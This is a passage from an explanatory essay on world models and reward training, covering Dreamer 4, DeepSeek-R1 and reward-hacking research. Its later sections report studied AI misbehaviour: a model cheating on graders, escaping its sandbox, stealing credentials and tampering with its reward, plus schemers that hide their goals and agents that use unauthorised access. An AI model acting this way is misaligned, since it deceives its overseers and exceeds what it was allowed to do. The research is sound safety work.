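These percentages are rough because each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, but the planner's advantage in handling objects is mostly too large to be due to chance. Planning was also practical, taking 16 seconds per movement. A planner built on Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per movement and never picked up an object and placed it elsewhere.

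But the system had important help from people. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two extra pictures, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination, and the planner switched between pictures after a fixed number of steps. Without the extra pictures, the planner would have to choose some movements that don't immediately make the scene look more like the goal. This requires planning further ahead, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

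The survey *World Models* (2026) repeats the claim that V-JEPA 2-AC plans "without any task-specific training or reward". This is correct about the training, and it makes V-JEPA 2-AC a better counterexample to the constructive claim than a base model, because V-JEPA 2-AC acts on physical objects. But the planner still ranks outcomes by their distance from the goal picture. One could call the negative of that distance a reward, which would support only the descriptive claim, because that reward played no part in training.

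### Practising inside a learned simulator

Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, also starts with a world model but adds reward afterwards. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, wanted it to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the real game during training. Finding diamonds takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because they first have to gather materials and make better and better tools.

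The data were 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. The world model first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. Then the system learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool, and to predict when a player would complete a task, with each completion counted as a reward. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, using reinforcement learning to increase the predicted rewards it earned.

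In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed for diamonds, in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitator built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on much more data, made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better after practice with reward than after its imitation stage alone, and the improvement was larger for harder items. As with the robot arm, people broke the problem down, giving the agent a fixed sequence of tasks leading up to the diamond.

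The world model learned mostly from prediction without rewards. When it was given the player's actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions at least 85% as well as when it had them for every hour, by the two measures the researchers used. People completed 14 of the 16 tasks they tried inside the simulated game. But the model's memory covers less than ten seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

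Two design choices guard against the errors described above. First, the world model wasn't trained on the half of the data that consisted of recordings in which a player completed a task, because a simulator trained mostly on successes would predict success too often, like the model trained only on the winning gambles. Second, the world model isn't given the task the agent is attempting. Otherwise, it might learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and generate a diamond whatever the agent did.

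Dreamer 3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds from reward alone in 1,400 hours of actual play, although it had simplified commands for making tools. Dreamer 4 therefore doesn't show that finding diamonds requires recordings of humans. It also doesn't prove that reward training is necessary, but it suggests why such training helps with long tasks. At 16 seconds per action, a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC would need more than four days to choose 24,000 actions, whereas training a policy does most of that work in advance.

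### Goals supplied at run time

These systems all learn much of what they know by prediction, but outcomes get ranked in different places:

| System | What ranks the outcomes | What a new kind of goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Rewards in the training data and the return in the request | New rewards for the old recordings, and new training |
| ESPER | The same, with average returns | The same |
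| V-JEPA 2-AC | The planner's cost | A new picture |
| Dreamer 4 | A learned reward | A new reward model, and more practice in the same simulator |

Of these systems, V-JEPA 2-AC separates knowledge from goals most completely. It only makes predictions until it is given an image of the goal, and the same network can be used to move a cup left or right depending on that image. Richens and colleagues recovered a world model from an agent that could pursue many goals. V-JEPA 2-AC works in the opposite direction, using a world model to pursue many goals, though so far only simple ones.

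A goal supplied at run time can still be bad. A picture of a cup on a shelf doesn't show whether the arm is allowed to knock over a glass on the way, and if the glass is outside the picture, the planner incurs no penalty for breaking it.

Searching for the best predicted outcome also tends to find the predictor's mistakes. If 800 plans are equally good and each prediction contains a random error, the planner will pick the plan whose error makes it look best. Assran and colleagues limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were unusual in the training data. Hafner and colleagues penalise the policy for moving too far from its imitation of human players. Chen and colleagues suggest that Decision Transformer doesn't need such limits because it never optimises against a learned estimate. It avoids the problem because it doesn't search for better actions, but for the same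 reason it can't work out the better route over the bridge.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with later updates, compares Dreamer 4 to language models, which also learn first from human data and then from reward. Training Dreamer 4 with reward changed only the small networks that choose actions and estimate their value, so its predictions of the game stayed the same. But a language model is its own world model, so training it with reward usually changes the predictor itself.

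## DeepSeek-R1: what reward training adds to a language model

We can measure that change by testing a base model, training it with reward, and testing it again. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this at large scale with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025 with a more polished model, DeepSeek-R1. The peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. A longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives most of the details.

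### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually train such a model on example answers before they use any reward. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped that stage and went straight to reinforcement learning. Each training step went like this:

1. A program picked 32 questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with test cases.
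2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A short template asked it to reason first and then answer.
3. Fixed rules gave each attempt a reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the template.
4. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. It made better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

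The size of the push depends on the attempt's advantage, which is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for the template. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 attempts are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

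After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Nature Asia's summary of the published paper gives 79.8% for R1.

The model's answers also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model went back over its own work. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so the model wasn't directly rewarded for writing more or checking its work. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point, so some of the gain came from having more room to write.

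Such scores could be misleading if the test problems were in the training text. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with maths tests, but acknowledges that its filter can't catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after the training, and R1 solved 75% of its problems.

### Could reward have done it alone?

DeepSeek calls its method "pure reinforcement learning", meaning that R1-Zero had no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate after its base training. But *DeepSeek-R1* says that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

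If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a round of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer for training to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, only about one round in 60,000 will include a correct answer.

The results of DeepSeek's early experiments also depended on the base model. Two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, didn't improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. But size can't be the only factor, because DeepSeek later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths. After reward training, it solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version its own developers trained to follow instructions.

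The researchers chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it came out before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have learned some of its reasoning style from them. Qwen2-Math-7B can't have learned from o1, so its improvement is better evidence that reward can bring out long reasoning in a model trained on little of it.

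Reward training from random weights would be far harder, because an untrained network picks every token with almost equal probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a correct answer ten tokens long, its chance of writing that answer is about 1 in 10⁵⁰. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, but not within any realistic amount of computing.

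AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even a game between two random players has a winner, so it got useful rewards from the first game. Someone could try to give a language model a similar start by rewarding single correct words, then short phrases, and so on. But they would have to design rewards that teach grammar, vocabulary and facts, all of which log loss teaches from existing text. Nobody appears to have built a capable language model this way.

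DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but text allows far more continuations than a board game, and the researchers found it hard to train a network to judge half-finished solutions.

### Reward as a reweighting of predictions

DeepSeek's training objective includes a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, which at first is the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out where training with such a penalty leads. The trained model π should maximise

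$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Here x is a complete text, r(x) is its reward, and p(x) is the probability that the base model gives it. The last average is the relative entropy between the two models, and β sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the base model. Without the penalty, the model would do best by always writing the text with the highest reward, like the maximiser that always says heads.

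The best possible π is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out a short proof. If we substitute this formula into the objective, J(π) becomes β ln Z minus β times the relative entropy between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The base model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the correct answer 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e = 0.27. Dividing 0.27 by the total of 1.17 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.23. A model that always gave the correct answer would earn the full reward of 1, but its penalty would be ln 10, or 2.3.

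| β | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.999 |

DeepSeek used a β of 0.001, so small that the ideal trained model would almost never give a wrong answer when a correct one was available. All correct solutions get the same reward, so the formula keeps them in the same proportions as in the base model. Sampling from the base model and discarding every answer that fails the check would give the same result without any training, but it could take a very large number of samples.

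DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, which let the model move further from where it started. In the example with β = 1, a second round of training would start from 0.23 and end at 0.45, and a third would end at 0.69.

Real networks give every text at least a tiny probability, so the formula doesn't rule out any answer in practice. Only an answer with a base probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, because the formula multiplies that probability by a finite number. With β = 0.001, the formula would raise a correct answer from one in a trillion to near certainty. Training doesn't achieve this because the model learns only from the attempts it samples, and an answer that rare will almost never turn up.

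Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works because it keeps the model close to the original predictor, not because it maximises reward. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty for moving away from that predictor makes a model's text repetitive and less fluent, and that a related method that isn't reinforcement learning gets comparable results.

Later experiments only partly support this. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out, and their models still became more accurate. When they added a small penalty, accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same. One possible reason is that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports. A standard training algorithm also limits how far the model moves at each step, so a model can stay fairly close to the base model without the explicit penalty.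 Staying close can't explain why R1-Zero improved, since the base model itself solves only 15.6% of the problems.

### New ability or more reliable ability?

The formula describes reward training as choosing among things the base model could already write. Whether R1-Zero and similar models can do anything new is therefore a question about how rare a correct solution was before training. Yue and colleagues tested this by letting base models and their reward-trained versions try each problem many times. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is

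$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

On a hypothetical test with two problems, A and B, a base model solves A on 30% of attempts and B on 2%. Reward training teaches it an approach that suits A, so it solves A on 95% of attempts but B on only 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average | Reward-trained model, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

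The reward-trained model does three times as well with one attempt but about half as well with 256. Training can cause this kind of loss because most groups of 16 attempts at B contain no success to reinforce, while training on A changes weights the model also uses for B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

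The base model was about as likely to write the reward-trained model's solutions as its own more typical ones. This suggests that the training hadn't introduced a new way of reasoning, but the comparison covered only two problems.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, even though the models had many attempts at each problem. Guessing could matter because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working behind the correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In a set of school maths problems, they found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, and for 23 of 25 for the reward-trained model. These hand-checked samples are small, but the result also held in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly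 helps.

The base model's advantage at 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. With a proof checker or a set of tests, a user could keep the attempts that pass. Like V-JEPA 2-AC's planner, the checker would rank outcomes at run time. Without a checker, the user has no good way to choose, and voting doesn't solve this if the right answer is rare. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without long reasoning, only from 9.3% to 13.4% on AIME. For most users, then, a model that is right 78% of the time provides usable answers that they couldn't get from a model that is only occasionally right.

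### The evidence from 2026

Many researchers still think that reward training only amplifies what the base model already contains. *AGPO* (2026), for example, bases a new training method on this view. But other recent work has found exceptions.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction of them became solvable during reward training, including on a benchmark that the training didn't use. But the model also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly cancelled out the gains, so a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. Training on only the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

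But a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Given another 256 attempts at each, the same model would solve about 23% of such problems without further training. Some apparent discoveries could therefore be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a higher total over a whole benchmark.

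*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the two sides look less opposed. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would probably all fail. If training on easier problems raises each step to 95%, the model solves the hard problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would almost never have completed the whole solution.

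On this account, a model can gain a new ability just by becoming more reliable at the kinds of step it can already perform. It gets past the sampling problem by practising those steps on problems it sometimes solves, so it never has to find the full 20-step solution by chance during training.

Evidence from inside the networks suggests that the change may be fairly shallow. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward training changes which outputs a model favours but largely preserves its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This fits the idea that reward training selects among skills the model already has, but arithmetic errors are a small part of reasoning.

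The losses may also be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that one reward for correct answers mixes up three jobs: keeping rare but useful solutions, making reliable ones more frequent, and discovering new ones. Ordinary reward training makes reliable solutions more frequent. The method tested in the paper protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and most of its advantage came from preserving the ability to solve them. The experiments used one family of models and two maths benchmarks, so the method may not work as well with other models or tasks.

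These findings cover only training on fairly short problems with a single final reward. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would take models past their base versions, and suggest that exploration over many rounds of interaction might do so. AlphaGo Zero is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

### Which gains came from prediction?

DeepSeek tested both the base model and R1-Zero on several benchmarks. The base model's AIME score in the table comes from the start of reward training.

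| Test | Base model | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 58.6 | 46.6 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 15.6 | 77.9 |

Reward training hardly changed general knowledge or reading, so R1-Zero's ability in these areas came almost entirely from prediction. The large gain was in mathematics, where the training gave rewards. R1-Zero got worse at following instructions, which its reward mostly didn't measure, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The improvement on short factual questions is more surprising, because practice in maths and programming shouldn't teach many obscure facts. Perhaps the longer reasoning helped the model recall facts it had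 already learned.

To make R1 easier to use, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then more reward training, then about 800,000 example answers, and then another round of reward training. R1 scored 83.3 on following instructions, but its AIME score was only slightly higher than R1-Zero's. Much of the reasoning in the examples came from R1-Zero and a later reward-trained version of the model, so the examples were not simply an alternative to reward.

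DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train smaller models to imitate R1, a method called distillation. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, while the same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reward training. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model with 7 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Like the chess transformer that learned from Stockfish, the small models needed no reward of their own, but they learned from solutions that a larger model had found with the help of reward. Prediction was the better way to pass on the skill, though not necessarily to discover it.

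For the largest models, the contributions are harder to separate. R1 solves 90.0% of the AIME problems if it has 64 attempts at each. To find out how many of these were beyond DeepSeek-V3-Base, we would need the base model's score with 64 attempts, but DeepSeek's comparison of the models has no base model scores for AIME, competitive programming or graduate-level science questions. Developers of closed models generally publish even less about their base models, and outside researchers can't run the comparison without access to them. Yue and colleagues compared models with at most 32 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of R1.

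## Reward hacking in language models: how reward changes behaviour

DeepSeek measured how reward training changed a model's test scores, but the training may also change the model's goals. A base model can continue a programming task as a careful engineer would, or as someone whose code does nothing but pass the given tests. If the second kind of text earns more reward, training will make it more common, as the reweighting formula from Korbak and colleagues predicts. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

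A model that has learned to cheat on tests may have picked up only a narrow habit. It may instead have learned to play a dishonest character, who would lie about other things too. Or it may now aim for high scores in general, and work honestly or break into a computer depending on which scores better. These three possibilities would look the same during training.

### Does reward teach a system to want reward?

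The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system with reward usually doesn't make it aim at reward. He counts a system as aiming at reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to do the same thing in similar situations. The robot has been processing images of rubbish and bins, and nothing it has done involved the button, so it probably learns rules such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". By the time it finds out what the button does, it already collects rubbish. It then has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor.

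Turner argues that training selects for anything that always goes together with high reward just as strongly as it selects for high reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a famous case in which an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a game learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

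Turner has since narrowed his argument twice. He first wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, but later withdrew this claim as not true in general. The training algorithm changes whichever weights would make the rewarded action more likely, and those aren't necessarily the weights that produced it. He added that his essay covers only model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't learn to predict the results of actions.

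DeepSeek's algorithm is a method of this kind, so the essay could still apply to language models. But Turner writes that he hasn't analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, which is a bigger gap. The robot began with no knowledge of buttons, whereas a base model has read about graders, test suites and people who cheat in exams. It can therefore write "the tests probably check only these three inputs" before it has received any reward. If attempts that contain such reasoning succeed more often, training will make the reasoning more common.

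Turner accepts that something like this can happen. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward can strengthen that thought, and they may come to care more about reward itself. He also notes that thoughts about reward could help with every task in a varied training programme, while a trick for solving mazes helps only with mazes. Companies now train models on a huge variety of tasks, so this exception matters more than it did in 2022.

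### Systems that plan for reward

Gwern Branwen, who came up with the Othello game with a "win" button, disagrees with Turner and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Branwen is clearly right about AIXI, which ranks its actions by expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its own reward, but thinks this has no practical relevance because he knows of no trained system that approaches AIXI.

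Value iteration, a textbook algorithm, also finds policies that go after reward wherever it is. It keeps a table of how valuable each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbours. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1,000 that is a hundred steps away is worth about 370 now. Earning 1 on every step forever is worth 100, so the policy goes to the distant reward. Turner gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world, but argues that value iteration is guaranteed to find such policies only under conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

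Most planners that learn from experience, such as MuZero, fall between these cases. Planning makes reward-seeking more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the rubbish robot predicts the reward of every plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction. Once it predicts that pressing the button will give more reward than collecting rubbish, it will press the button, even if it has never done so before. But if it learned its predictions only from rubbish and bins, it may predict no reward for the button and so not press it.

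The distinction is even less clear for language models. The algorithm that trains them may contain no planning, but the model can write out a plan for satisfying the grader before it acts.

### Reward-seekers and their relatives

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines which motivations training would favour most. It argues that reward-seeking is one of several. These motivations all lead to similar behaviour in training, but to different behaviour when the system gets an unusual opportunity.

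| Type | What it aims at | If offered maximum reward for visibly bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | High reward on the current task | Takes it |
| Influence-seeker | Being the system that developers keep and use | Refuses, to avoid replacement |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that requires being kept and used | Refuses, for the same reason |
| Kludge | A collection of narrower drives | Depends on the drives |

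Redwood considers reward-seeking plausible because it is one simple goal that works in every task. A schemer must also reason that high reward serves its long-term goal, and that it should stop pursuing reward once it no longer does. If that reasoning never changes what the system does in training, it may fade. An influence-seeker's tendency to secure its position by means other than scoring well in training could fade in the same way, so this argument doesn't favour influence-seekers over schemers.

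Redwood calls the offer in the last column an honest test. Developers give a model real control over its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do so even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, because it doesn't care about later tasks. But the test only works if the model believes the offer, since a model that suspects the developers will interrupt it may behave well for that reason.

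If a developer finds a reward-seeker this way and trains against the behaviour, the next model may care only about the task, or it may have learned not to trust honest tests. It may also have become an influence-seeker, which is much harder to detect. Redwood worries most that developers under competitive pressure will keep training until the warning signs disappear.

A reward-seeker is safer than a schemer in some ways. If it is monitoring another copy of itself, it gains nothing from covering up for the copy, so it will probably report bad behaviour if it expects a reward for doing so. It is also less likely to attempt a takeover if each task is short. But if it treats a whole deployment as one long task, it has much more time to gain control of its reward.

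Details of the training algorithm can also change which motivations training favours. With DeepSeek's algorithm, each correct attempt had an advantage of 1.73 when 4 of 16 were correct. If one correct attempt could make the other three fail, its advantage would rise to 3.87. Redwood therefore lists AIs that want to outperform parallel attempts as another possible type. Separate attempts normally can't affect each other, so sabotaging another attempt would require a flaw in the training setup.

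### Steps that pay off later

Training can favour steps such as gaining access or avoiding interruption even if the model doesn't want reward, because these steps help with many tasks. Philosophers call them instrumental goals. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and starting a long task by using a password that nobody gave it raises its chance of success from 40% to 60%. If half the attempts use the password, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Attempts that use the password then have an average advantage of (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2, and the others have −0.2. Training therefore makes the agent use the password more often, although no rule rewarded doing so.

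If a person instead rated each step as it happened, they could rate the use of the password badly. The delay matters because a reward at the end reinforces the whole sequence of steps that led to it. The effect should be strongest in long tasks with many chances to gain something useful, and weak in a maths problem, where the model has nothing to acquire.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the model OLMo-3-7B-Think the same 76 tasks at each stage of its post-training. The tasks covered subjects such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning.

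| Stage | Share of answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 22.4% |
| After reward training | 11.8% |

The model showed less instrumental reasoning after reward training than before it, and preference training produced a large part of the rise. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% after reward training.

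The peak at step 200 may not be real. It differs from the result of preference training by only six tasks, and a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the answers at that step. The final drop is better supported. Since the imitation stage, 13 tasks had changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 had changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

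But the drop may have occurred because some later responses were cut off before the model reached the relevant part. Alparslan and colleagues limited each response to a length of 1,024, and reward training often makes a model's reasoning much longer. The tasks also measure what a model writes about shutdown or copying itself, not what it does when it has the opportunity. The result is decent evidence that rewarding checkable answers doesn't automatically make a model write like a power-seeker, but we can infer little from it about agents that earn rewards for long tasks on real computers.

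### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether learning to cheat on coding tasks affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to trick the reward system could also begin to deceive and sabotage. The Decoder also reports that strict instructions not to hack made this worse.

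Because the researchers supplied hints, the experiment shows what can happen once a model cheats, but not how often a model would discover the cheats on its own. Cheating also doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to hack rewards both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. However, an internal feature that the paper associates with a "toxic persona" was more active in the hacking version of GPT-4o than in the normal one.

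A larger Anthropic experiment found misbehaviour that was severe but depended on the situation. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew were hackable. The environments came from Anthropic's real training, and the researchers consider the result a plausible picture of a training run without the company's usual precautions.

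The model, called Hacker-Opus, cheated on more than code. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score.

But when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not have scored well, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the current task. They classify it as a reward-seeker in Redwood's sense. It behaves much like a system aiming for high scores, and not much like a character who is dishonest about everything. Hacker-Opus also shows that Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking in practice, at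 least for a language model trained on enough hackable tasks.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for why a narrow bad habit can spread to other behaviour. They start from the simulator account of base models and propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those a base model can already play. In their view, this character then largely determines how the finished system behaves.

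On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If the Assistant cheats, the model becomes more likely to play a character who cheats and to show that character's other traits. A small calculation, using invented probabilities of cheating, shows how the instructions change this evidence. Suppose the model starts with a 99% chance of playing an honest character and a 1% chance of playing a dishonest one, and training then shows the Assistant cheating.

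| Instructions in training | Honest character cheats | Dishonest character cheats | Chance of dishonesty after one example | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't cheat" | 1% | 50% | 34% | 99.9% |
| Nothing about cheating | 10% | 50% | 5% | 56% |
| "Please cheat" | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% |

Someone who cheats on request is just following instructions, but someone who cheats after being told not to is probably dishonest, which would explain why Anthropic's strict instructions made things worse. Marks and colleagues compare rewarding a model for cheating on request to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

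The example assumes that the model updates on evidence exactly according to Bayes' rule. Real training is messier, but developers can use the general idea. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a method that adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. For example, they asked for code that works only on the supplied test cases, and trained on answers that did this. When the request was later removed, the models were less likely to show the behaviour. Prompts that brought out more of the behaviour before training protected better against learning it.

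In many of these experiments, the model learned by imitating examples and received no reward. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code this way and then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Training a model to predict bad examples can therefore also give it a bad character. With reward, nobody has to write the bad examples, because the model finds them by trial and error.

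### What inoculation leaves behind

A model trained to misbehave only on request can still misbehave when it isn't asked to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) that described them as malicious and evil. These copies gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under various other system prompts, including a benign one. The prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

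*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the original request as a learned trigger, because restoring it or using a similar one can bring the bad behaviour back. The persona account can explain this. If training shows the Assistant being evil whenever a certain kind of prompt appears, the model learns that association and has to infer which other prompts are of that kind.

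Another approach teaches the distinction earlier, in midtraining, a stage between base training and post-training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested this on models later trained on risky advice. One version reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions similar to the training data, and from 0.41 to 0.17 on different ones. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about as well on the others.

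Inoculation also doesn't fix the reward hacking itself. A model that cheats only because someone asked it to may have a decent character, but the developer still doesn't have working code. And if the model has learned to treat the presence of tests as permission to cheat, it may also cheat when a user runs tests.

### The evidence for characters

Marks and colleagues collect other odd results that fit their account. In one experiment, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also answered that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the late nineteenth century would. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

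Assistants also describe themselves in ways that developers have no obvious reason to reward in post-training. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people like sugar. When researchers started one version of Claude's answer with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. The simplest explanation is that the model drew on characters from its training text.

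Post-training apparently reuses what the network learned about people from prediction, and the best evidence comes from the network's internal states. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and researchers could increase or reduce misaligned behaviour by changing the feature's activity. Another study found a direction in several models' internal states that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from base training may simply be easier to find and interpret than new ones.

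### Is there an agent behind the character?

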